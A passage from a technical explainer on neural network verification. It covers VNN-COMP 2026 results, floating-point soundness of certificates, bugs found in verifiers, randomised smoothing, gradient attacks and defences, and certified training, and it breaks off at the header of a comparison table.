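The α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify in 2025. It removes parts of a box without creating new subproblems. In the running example at t = 2.5, one clip completes the proof, as in the zonotope's second pass.

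At t = 2.2, one clip is not enough, but the verifier can clip repeatedly. The first linear bound is y ≤ x₁ + 2, so the inputs left after the first round have x₁ ≥ 0.2. This lower limit rises to 0.74 after the second round and 0.98 after the third. The upper bound on y over the remaining inputs is then about 2.02, which is below 2.2.

Clipping works with both kinds of splitting because the narrower box also tightens the intervals of the hidden neurons. In Kaulen and colleagues' report, the developers say that it can reduce both problem size and running time by more than 50 per cent when verifying that a controller is stable. This is their own figure for one kind of problem with few inputs, so it may not hold for images.

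### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives the most recent comparison of these methods. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The rules limit the total time per benchmark to six hours, although Ladner and colleagues list 15 hours for the aircraft-taxiing benchmark and 11.5 for the one on electricity grids. Tools earn no extra points for solving a problem faster. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score proportionally, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

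The organisers ran the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Ten tools used a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, and three used one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor. The report's text gives the number of teams as 11, while its tables list 13 tools. The numbers agree if Vanderbilt University and Stony Brook University, which entered two tools each, are each counted as one team.

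The regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems. The table shows how many problems some of the tools solved, with 2025 totals for those that also took part that year.

| Tool | Proved safe | Counterexamples | Total 2026 | Share | Total 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 93.8% | 2,575 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92.1% | – |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79.4% | 2,092 |
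| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 78.2% | 2,437 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | 52.7% | 1,872 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46.0% | – |

SuperSimple, a baseline verifier written by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, does no splitting. It runs an attack and then computes linear bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, but only 27 per cent as many proofs. The more elaborate methods therefore help mainly with proving properties, and a user who only wants to find faults gets most of them from the attack. The gap in proofs does not measure the effect of splitting alone, because α,β-CROWN also uses cuts and ran with a graphics processor, whereas SuperSimple ran without one.

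The totals for the two years do not show how much the tools improved, because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026. α,β-CROWN solved 589 more problems in 2026, but its share of the maximum score was almost the same, 97.9 per cent in 2025 and 97.7 per cent in 2026. The organisers have suggested a fixed set of benchmarks for measuring progress from year to year.

NeuralSAT fell from second place in 2025 to fourth in 2026, partly because it lost points for wrong or missing counterexamples. Vibecheck, a new entrant, finished only 56 problems behind the winner, α,β-CROWN.

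#### Transformers and VGG16

The results are much weaker on transformers than overall. The benchmark has 200 problems on two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, and the perturbation radius is only 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Within the 100-second limit, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the problems, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70.

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, returned "holds" for all 200. No other tool found a counterexample to any of these verdicts, but this is weak confirmation because the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which a strong attack found one. A program that always returned "holds" could have had the same result, and the designers warn that the remaining images may not expose an unsound verifier.

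On VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The time limits average 20 minutes. Some properties allow changes to only a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. If only a few pixels vary, many neurons may stay stable despite the network's size. Eighteen chosen problems are too few to show how often VGG16 is robust on ordinary photographs.

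### Why the solved share depends on the selection

The 93.8 per cent share applies only to this collection of problems, many of which the benchmark designers chose for their difficulty. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images that plain CROWN could already prove robust. SuperSimple consequently proved none of their 400 problems, although it found 68 counterexamples. Its share of proofs would have been higher on a random sample of images. Another benchmark, on networks trained for certification, deliberately includes problems on which α,β-CROWN had timed out.

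Other choices make the share higher. The safeNLP benchmark supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 problems, and 662 of those have counterexamples that even SuperSimple's attack can find. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's share drops slightly, to 90.9 per cent, but SuperSimple's drops from 46 to 31.7 per cent.

α,β-CROWN left 209 problems unsolved, 190 of them from five benchmarks of image classifiers. In a sixth benchmark, on traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. The traffic-sign networks use a sign function in place of ReLU, and the perturbation radii go up to 15 levels of brightness.

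The developers also know the benchmarks in advance and can tune their tools to them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track. This does not make its results wrong, but a user with a different network and default settings may see a different ranking.

König tested that situation with eight complete verifiers in their default settings. His collection has 79 image classifiers from the research literature. He used 100 images for each and a main ℓ∞ radius of 0.012, about 3/255. The experiments took roughly one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time.

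The tools solved different problems. Of 2,500 problems with ReLU networks for handwritten digits, 2,308 were solved by at least one of the three verifiers that use graphics processors, but only 948 were solved by all three. For the five verifiers that use ordinary processors, the corresponding counts were 1,913 and 42. Running several verifiers on the same problem can therefore settle more cases than running the best one alone. König also points out that the two groups are hard to compare fairly, because an ordinary processor can work on a separate problem with each of its cores, while one problem occupies the whole graphics processor.

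## What a certificate guarantees

At t = 2.5 in the running example, the verdict "holds" means that if the network has exactly these weights, and x₁ and x₂ are real numbers between −1 and 1, then y is below 2.5. Retraining the network, or storing its weights with fewer digits, produces a different network that the proof does not cover. The proof also doesn't apply at x₁ = 1.001, and it doesn't show that class A is the right answer. Finally, it assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers run the network with rounded numbers.

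### Rounding in the network

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of each operation. Single precision (float32), the usual format for these networks, keeps about seven decimal digits, and double precision (float64) keeps about sixteen. Because of rounding, the order of additions can change the result. In float64, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding the last two first gives 0.6.

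The conclusion of a correct proof about real numbers can therefore be false for the program that people run. Suppose t is 2.000000001. Since y never exceeds 2, the network provably returns class A on the whole square. But float32 has no number between 2 and about 2.00000024, so a program that uses it stores t as 2. At the input (1, 0), y is also 2, which is not below the stored t, so the program returns class B.

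Most verifiers assume real arithmetic rather than floating-point arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among them.

A network's actual execution can contradict its certificate. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found such cases for a complete verifier and showed that an incomplete one can also give wrong results. Even a verifier with loose bounds may not leave enough room for rounding. Murray found false certificates for one such verifier, a Lipschitz-based certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness.

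How much this matters depends on where the network comes from. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, the false certificates in float32 had ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to be of interest. At the usual radii, 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates. For networks with deliberately manipulated weights, the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for handwritten digits and 7.9 per cent of those for small colour photographs. These are lower bounds, because the search can miss cases. The manipulated digit network was still 98.33 per cent accurate, against 98.40 per cent for the original, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the manipulation. A real-arithmetic certificate is therefore reasonable evidence about a network its user has trained, but weak evidence about one from an untrusted supplier.

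### What it costs to account for rounding

A verifier also rounds its own calculations. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes how PyRAT guards against this with outward rounding. For each operation, PyRAT computes a lower and an upper floating-point number with the real result between them, so rounding can only widen the bounds. This mode works only on a CPU, and users can switch it off for a faster analysis. In VNN-COMP 2026, PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU, and any bounds it computed on the GPU lacked this protection. The paper also defines the network over real numbers, so outward rounding accounts for the verifier's rounding but not for rounding in the network itself.

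To cover the network as well, Murray adds a term to the Lipschitz check. If K is a Lipschitz constant of the margin, the method certifies an input when

margin > K · ε + D,

where D bounds how much rounding can reduce the margin, both at the input and anywhere in the ball. Simply choosing a larger K would not work. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount between two inputs however close they are, so the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant. The method also checks that no value becomes too large for the format. Before deployment, a user can run the network in float64 and use the measured differences to tighten D.

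The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for Murray's method and for GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors.

| Images | Murray, real | Murray, float32 | Murray, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, real | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
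| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |

GPUPoly loses more certificates because it adds a rounding allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances build up through the layers. The comparison favours GPUPoly in two ways, since it had to certify a smaller region and Murray counted only part of its rounding error. But the networks were trained for Lipschitz certification, which favours Murray's method. Neither tool lost any certificates in float64, and neither certified anything in float16, a shorter format.

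The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network but loses about one point, so network size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input numbers, and the norm of a CIFAR-10 image can be 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST.

Murray's guarantee assumes standard rounding of each operation, so it does not cover chips and libraries that merge operations or use reduced precision. A more direct approach is to verify the program code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test problems in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and evaluates eight general software verifiers on them. According to Murray, such verifiers solve few of these problems.

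### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers, like other software, also have bugs. In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou returned "holds" for every problem in the vision-transformer benchmark. No other tool produced a counterexample, but the verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Problems with known answers can expose such errors. The SAT ReLU benchmark uses 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, so it can catch both false proofs and false counterexamples. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead plant counterexamples that are hard to find. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points and to resist attacks elsewhere. They then kept only the points that strong attacks had missed, including an attack with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 counterexamples, and a verifier that returns "holds"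 on any problem that contains one is wrong. The benchmark also contains problems without planted counterexamples, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

The tests found false proofs from three well-known verifiers. On one network with average pooling, which replaces each small block of values by its mean, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both returned "holds" for all nine problems when they split on neurons. Both use the auto_LiRPA library, which silently computed wrong bounds whenever the pooling window did not move by exactly its own width. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 19 of 20 transformer problems and for all ten problems on a network with tanh activations. Its developers suspected the connection to a solver, but the exact cause remained unknown. PyRAT gave no false proofs, although it did not support the transformers.

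The pooling bug shows why agreement between verifiers can be weak evidence. Two tools gave the same wrong answer because they shared faulty code.

Verifiers can also be tested on problems known to be robust. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) construct problems that they can mathematically prove robust in advance. They found a programming bug and several numerical tolerance issues in widely used verifiers.

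VNN-COMP also counts wrong results and claims of a violation that lack a valid counterexample. The table gives the 2026 figures that Ladner and colleagues report for the regular track.

| Tool | Wrong results or missing counterexamples | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
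| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, are not on this list. The counts combine false "holds" results, which can lead someone to deploy an unsafe network, with missing counterexamples, which mostly waste time. Agate's developer attributes its poor performance partly to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples, so the 955 should not be read as 955 false proofs. NeuralSAT's 94 and nnenum's 58 have no such breakdown.

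A low error count on these benchmarks does not establish soundness either. SobolBox searches for the network's highest and lowest outputs and returns "holds" if none that it finds violates the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", yet SobolBox received credit for 204 of them and has only two entries in the error column.

### Counterexamples at the edge of the region

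Until 2026, the competition's tolerance on inputs allowed for rounding, but it also changed the problem. In the running example with t = 2.0001, "holds" is correct on the square. But a tolerance of 0.0001 also allows the input (1.0001, 0), which gives y = 2.0002, so "violated" would count as correct too.

The organisers now check the input against the exact limits. They then run the network on a CPU in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime and compare its output with the specification. They still allow an output tolerance of 10⁻⁴, because a real counterexample near the boundary can give slightly different values in different programs. A counterexample that meets the output condition only within this tolerance earns full points, but they do not use it to penalise a tool that returned "holds".

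This is a compromise, because at t = 2.00005 the input (1, 0) would still earn points as a counterexample even though the property holds. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so using one fixed version of it makes borderline decisions reproducible but still dependent on the software.

### Trusting a verifier written by an AI system

Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, is a good test of how useful these checks are. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University call it "vibe-coded" because AI, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code under their direction. They describe its branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new", so users may have no published method to compare the solver's code with.

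Vibecheck's counterexamples require little trust because the organisers check each one, but its proofs require more. No tool refuted any of the proofs, and the totals imply that α,β-CROWN proved most of the same properties. α,β-CROWN's counterexamples leave about 2,190 properties that could hold, so its 1,982 proofs and Vibecheck's 1,947 must share at least about 1,700. This overlap considerably strengthens the case for the shared proofs, but the rest have less support. It is also hard to judge how independent the two programs are, because an AI system may have learned from α,β-CROWN's public code.

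Competition results give little evidence of how Vibecheck behaves on new kinds of layers, which is where the SoundnessBench bugs were. But the same concern applies to verifiers written by people, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou have all returned false proofs. Evidence that does not depend on who wrote the program would be a better reason for trust.

Murray's work comes closer to this. He also used AI systems throughout, including to write formal proofs, but the theorem prover Rocq checks every step of those proofs. Murray audited the definitions, assumptions and statements of the main theorems, which Rocq cannot validate. However, a separate Python program issues the certificates, and it has no formal proof. Murray compared its real-arithmetic part with a verified certifier on three networks and found identical results.

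### Proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers can support a "holds" result with evidence that anyone can check, just as a counterexample supports "violated". If they split the problem into cases, they record the cases and, for each one, a list of multipliers that combine its linear constraints into a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

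In the running example at t = 2.5, one case has z₁ non-negative and z₂ negative, so y = x₁ + x₂. A counterexample would need y ≥ 2.5, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1. Adding these three inequalities, each with multiplier 1, gives 2.5 ≤ 2, which is a contradiction. A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole region and that each sum gives a contradiction. It can use exact fractions, and because it doesn't search, it can be much simpler than the verifier.

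Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proofs of this kind to Marabou in 2022. They reported that the method succeeded on almost all the ACAS Xu problems they tried, with minimal overhead. That is plausible for Marabou, whose simplex solver already works with the numbers the proof needs, but the overhead may not be as low for the fastest verifiers. A tool that bounds thousands of subproblems at once would have to store a proof entry for each one, and the checker would have to repeat the arithmetic exactly.

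The checker can have bugs too. One response is to write it in a theorem prover and prove it correct, as researchers have done in Imandra with a checker for Marabou's proofs. Zhou and colleagues point out that proof production works only for the verifier it was built for, so it can't be used to test most other tools. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs for "holds" results, though Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal.

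A user with a checked proof would no longer have to trust Vibecheck or any other verifier, but the proof would still normally be about a network that computes with real numbers.

### Statistical certificates

Some methods described as "certified" give a guarantee that can fail with a small probability. The best known is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. It builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the original network predicts most often.

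Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and let p be a lower bound on the probability that the network predicts class A for a noisy copy of the input. If p is above ½, the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere within the ℓ2 radius

ε = s · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For s = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the radius is 0.64.

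The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of the classes, in which a flat boundary separates A from the other classes. Moving the input a distance d straight towards that boundary lowers the probability of A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The probability reaches ½ when d equals the radius.

The formula is a theorem, but p must be estimated from samples. Even if the network assigns class A to all of 1,000 noisy copies, one can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence only that p is at least 0.993. With s = 0.5, this limits the radius to 1.23. The method needs only the network's predictions, so it works on networks far too large for exact verification. However, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, and each prediction requires running the network many times.

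For large networks, NNV and its Python successor n2v offer a statistical method that uses conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the method draws n random inputs from the region and records the largest output. The chance that one more random input gives a larger output is at most 1/(n + 1), averaged over repeated samples.

After 99 draws in the running example, the next draw has at least a 99 per cent chance of giving a y no larger than the largest seen. At t = 1.99, the draws will probably miss every counterexample, as in the earlier random search. The statistical statement is still correct because it concerns random inputs, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Because counterexamples exist, a sound verifier would have to return "violated" or "unknown".

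### Inputs outside the test set

A proof of local robustness covers only the ball around one input. A new image will almost never lie in any of the balls around the test images. For example, two handwritten 3s usually differ by nearly the full brightness range in at least one pixel, while the certified ℓ∞ radius may be only a few levels out of 255.

Certified accuracy on a test set is therefore a statistical estimate of how often the network will be correct and provably robust, even when every certificate is a proof. Murray's basic float32 method reached 95.17 per cent on 10,000 handwritten digits. If future digits come from the same source, their certified accuracy should be between about 94.7 and 95.6 per cent, allowing for sampling error. This estimate does not identify which digits will fail, and it no longer applies if the writers or the scanner change.

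A system can instead certify each input as it arrives. Murray's check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop, which is fast enough for many uses, whereas branch and bound can take minutes. The designers then need a safe fallback for inputs that fail the check. They can also prove properties over the whole operating range, as with some of the ACAS Xu rules. Such a proof covers future inputs that stay within that range.

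### Use in aviation

The aviation sector has shown particular interest in this evidence because developers need an authority's approval before installing safety-critical software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published a joint technical report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), in April 2023. Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned work that shows, with enough confidence, that a trained system meets its requirements.

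In its description of the component-life benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, Collins Aerospace calls assessing a trained model's correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that the model has no unintended functions. The benchmark's three networks produce estimates that can help to schedule maintenance or inform pilots about a component's condition during flight. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, which is small enough for current verifiers to handle.

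The benchmark's robustness properties allow changes to between 2 and 16 readings around randomly chosen test points. Its monotonicity properties are also local and consider shifts of 5 to 20 per cent. Both provide evidence only around those points. The properties that set ranges for the readings and the estimate would be more useful to an authority, because they also apply to readings that nobody has recorded yet.

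ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods when assessing the robustness of neural networks. Neither this standard nor the ForMuLA report is in itself a legal requirement. A developer seeking approval would also have to show that the aircraft's computer runs the network that the verifier analysed.

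## Certified accuracy compared with accuracy under attack

A verifier can fail to prove that a robust image is robust, and an attack can fail to find a counterexample that exists. For one network, one set of test images, one norm and one radius, it follows that

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have no counterexample. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on it because a sound verifier certifies only robust images. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound because an attack removes a correctly classified image from the count only by finding a counterexample, which proves that the image is not robust. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues use these bounds as an interval for true robust accuracy, which can rarely be computed exactly.

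Each correctly classified image is certified, refuted or undecided, and the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is the share of images left undecided. This holds only when both are measured on the same network. The best published figures for the two usually belong to very different networks, and most of the difference between those figures does not come from undecided images.

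### How gradient attacks search

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, needs only one gradient. It tries to increase the loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, derive the attack by replacing the loss near the original input x₀ with a linear function. On the ℓ∞ ball, that function is largest at the corner

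x = x₀ + ε · sign(∇L(x₀)),

where ∇L is the gradient and "sign" replaces each positive entry by 1 and each negative entry by −1. Linear bounds choose the worst corner by the same rule. There, however, the linear function is a proven bound on the network, while here it is an approximation that may be poor away from x₀.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one large one:

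1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient there, and move each coordinate by a fixed step in the direction of its sign.
3. If a coordinate has left its permitted range, move it back to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times. If the class has not changed, restart from another random point.

In the running example with t = 1.5, the attack tries to raise y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to 1.5 or more. The result depends on where it starts:

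- If x₁ is greater than |x₂|, both sums are positive and y = 2x₁. The attack raises x₁ to 1, where y = 2.
- If x₂ is greater than |x₁|, only the first sum is positive and y = x₁ + x₂. The attack raises both inputs until it reaches (1, 1), where y = 2. Starts with x₂ below −|x₁| lead to (1, −1) in the same way.
- If x₁ is below −|x₂|, both sums are negative, so y is 0 at the starting point and everywhere near it. The gradient is zero and the attack never moves.

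The flat region is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which covers a quarter of the square. With 20 steps of 0.1, every start outside it succeeds. The probability that n random starts all fail is therefore (1/4)ⁿ, which is 25 per cent for one start, about 0.1 per cent for five and about one in a million for ten.

FGSM does worse here because it starts at the centre of the square, where both sums are zero. Standard software sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0, so the computed gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original input.

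Following the gradient matters most when counterexamples are rare. PGD with ten restarts of 20 steps evaluates about 200 points. At t = 1.5, 200 random draws would almost certainly find a counterexample too. At t = 1.99, they would find none with probability 0.61, while PGD's failure rate stays at one in a million.

For a real image classifier, nobody knows what share of starting points fail to lead an attack to an existing counterexample. If it were 99.9 per cent, 1,000 restarts would all fail with probability 0.37. This can happen in practice, as an attack with 1,000 restarts missed the counterexamples planted in SoundnessBench.

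#### AutoAttack

PGD also depends on its settings, and a badly chosen step size or loss can make a weak network look robust. Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy.** This version of PGD adjusts its own step size. It begins with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves the step and returns to the best point so far.
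2. **Targeted APGD.** The attack aims at one particular wrong class at a time, for up to nine classes. Its loss is a difference between scores divided by another difference between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change it.
3. **Targeted FAB.** This attack looks for the closest input on the boundary between two classes and succeeds if that input lies within the radius.
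4. **Square Attack.** It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that reduce the margin. It uses only the network's scores, so a flat gradient does not stop it.

An image counts as correct under AutoAttack only if all four of its attacks fail. On CIFAR-10, testing such an image takes about 1,900 gradient steps and up to 5,000 further runs of the network. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

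### The comparison in the DLV paper

Huang and colleagues compared DLV with two attacks, FGSM and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), on 500 randomly chosen handwritten digits. JSMA tries to change few pixels. For a chosen wrong class, it looks for pixels where an increase in brightness raises that class's score and lowers the total of the other scores. It multiplies the two effects, changes the pixels with the largest product, and repeats.

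For this test, DLV worked in the first hidden layer and followed a single path through its features. The success rate is the share of images for which a method found a class change. Huang and colleagues averaged the distances over those images only.

| Method | Setting | Success rate | Average ℓ1 distance | Average ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
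| FGSM | ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| DLV | Up to 75 neurons | 52.3% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| DLV | Up to 150 neurons | 79% | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| DLV | Up to 450 neurons | 98% | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| JSMA | θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| JSMA | θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.11 |

At the settings where all three methods succeeded on at least 97 per cent of the images, JSMA needed the smallest changes by both measures, followed by DLV and then FGSM. DLV took one to two minutes per image, while JSMA took about ten minutes to work through ten classes. FGSM was the fastest because it processes many images together.

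The distances appear to be averages over pixels, as in the traffic-sign experiment, and the FGSM rows support this. If 60 per cent of the pixels change by 0.1 and the rest cannot change because they are already black or white, the average change is 0.06 and the root mean square change is 0.077. If the distances are averages, the ordinary ℓ2 distance is 28 times the figure in the table, or about 3 for JSMA and 9 for FGSM at ε = 0.4.

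The rows are hard to compare because each distance is averaged only over successful attacks. FGSM at ε = 0.1 has the smallest ℓ2 distance in the table, but only because it succeeds on just the 17.5 per cent of images that are easiest to change. In a separate test on one picture of a 7, Huang and colleagues let DLV search many paths among the input pixels. It found an image at a distance of 0.14 that the network classified as a 3, compared with a distance of 0.17 for JSMA. The ranking of the methods can depend on how long each one searches.

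This experiment compares three searches and does not measure certified accuracy. With up to 150 neurons, DLV found no class change for 21 per cent of the images. Those images are undecided, because DLV followed only one order of features before reaching its limit. With 450 neurons, only 2 per cent remained, so most of the 21 per cent had a counterexample a little further away. The rows also cover different regions, since FGSM's setting limits the change to each pixel, while DLV's limits the number of hidden neurons that may change. The results therefore cannot be placed in the inequality, which needs a single radius in a single norm.

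According to Huang and colleagues, FGSM and similar attacks provide no guarantee because each follows a ladder without branches, and the boxes along one ladder do not cover the region. Single-path DLV also gives up most of the branching, so in this comparison it provided no more of a guarantee than the attacks did.

### Defences that passed weak attacks

A change to a network can make gradient attacks fail more often without making the network more robust. Suppose a developer multiplies both scores in the running example by 1,000. Every prediction stays the same, so the network is as unsafe as before. But the gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to the probability of class B. Where A's scaled score leads B's by 200, that probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which float32 stores as zero. PGD can move only from points where the original margin is below about 0.1, so the share of starting points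 from which it fails rises from 25 to about 83 per cent. An attack that maximises y directly lowers that share to 25 per cent again.

Defensive distillation, a well-known defence from 2016, made a network's scores much larger and stopped the attacks of the time. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner replaced the attacks' loss with one based on score differences and found counterexamples for every image they tried.

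Other defences process the input in a way that has no useful gradient. For instance, rounding x₁ and x₂ to the nearest tenth makes the output flat almost everywhere, so PGD fails from nearly every starting point, even though (1, 0) is still a counterexample. An attacker can keep the rounding when running the network and ignore it when computing the gradient. If a defence randomises the input, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

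Researchers have repeatedly tested published defences with attacks designed for them:

- In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten of the methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples.
- In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on unhelpful gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.
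- In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all 13 defences they selected from recent conferences, although most of the developers had tried to design attacks against their own defence.
- Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, the accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

In the 2018 study, the two defences that did not rely on unhelpful gradients both used adversarial training. This method runs an attack on the training images at every step and trains the network to classify the altered images correctly. It remains the standard way to get high accuracy under attack.

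The researchers often chose defences that looked breakable, so these counts are not a reliable estimate of how often defences fail. They are still evidence that a network's measured accuracy under attack can fall whenever someone finds a better attack. Certified accuracy can only rise as verifiers improve, provided the old certificates were sound.

AutoAttack does not solve this problem, because its settings are fixed and a new defence may happen to withstand attacks that use them. RobustBench therefore restricts its leaderboard to deterministic networks with useful gradients, and it accepts results from other attacks that lower an entry's accuracy.

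### Training for certification

Ordinary networks are hard to certify, so researchers train networks with the verifier in mind. The ideal training loss would be the highest loss in the ball around each image. Computing that exactly is as hard as verification, but it has bounds on both sides:

loss on an attacked image ≤ highest loss in the ball ≤ loss from over-approximated scores.

Adversarial training minimises the left side, while certified training in its original form minimises the right side, usually with interval bounds. At each step, the program propagates a box through the network, takes the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible score of every other class, and computes the loss from these. If the loss is small enough, the image is certified.

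Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of accuracy. The bounds are loose, so the network has to give up useful behaviour merely to keep the boxes small. Two later methods reduce this cost:

**SABR** propagates a smaller box placed around a point found by an attack. In the running example, the attack reaches (1, 0), and a box of radius 0.1 is centred at (0.9, 0) to keep it inside the square. Interval bounds give y ≤ 2.2 on this box, compared with y ≤ 4 on the whole square.

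**MTL-IBP** mixes the two sides directly. With a weight w between 0 and 1, its loss is

(1 − w) · (loss on an attacked image) + w · (loss from interval bounds).

Neither loss is a valid upper bound on the highest loss in the ball. This does not affect the certificates, because they come from a sound verifier that checks the network after training, and their validity does not depend on how the weights were obtained.

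#### Why looser bounds can train better

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) point out in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training with linear relaxations has consistently given worse results than training with intervals, even though the relaxations give tighter bounds. They cite Jovanović and colleagues, who attribute this to losses that are discontinuous and hard to optimise.

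The running example shows such a jump. Under the minimum-area rule, the lower line of each unstable ReLU has slope 1 or 0, depending on which end of its interval is further from zero. Adding a small bias d to both sums makes each range from −2 + d to 2 + d. When d is slightly negative, the slopes are 0 and the lower bound on y is 0, but when d becomes slightly positive, the slopes switch to 1 and the bound drops to about −2. Training changes biases by tiny amounts at every step, so a single step can move the bound by about 2. The interval bounds hardly change, since the upper bound is 4 + 2d and the lower bound stays at 0.

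Training also changes which bounds are tight. Mao and colleagues found that interval training produces networks on which interval bounds lose less precision from layer to layer. Training with other relaxations does not have this effect. A relaxation that is much tighter on an existing network can therefore be worse for training a new one.

#### Comparing the methods

CTBench, a library and benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, retrains the main methods under the same conditions. The table combines its results with those for AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues. Each cell gives accuracy on unperturbed images, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

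| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
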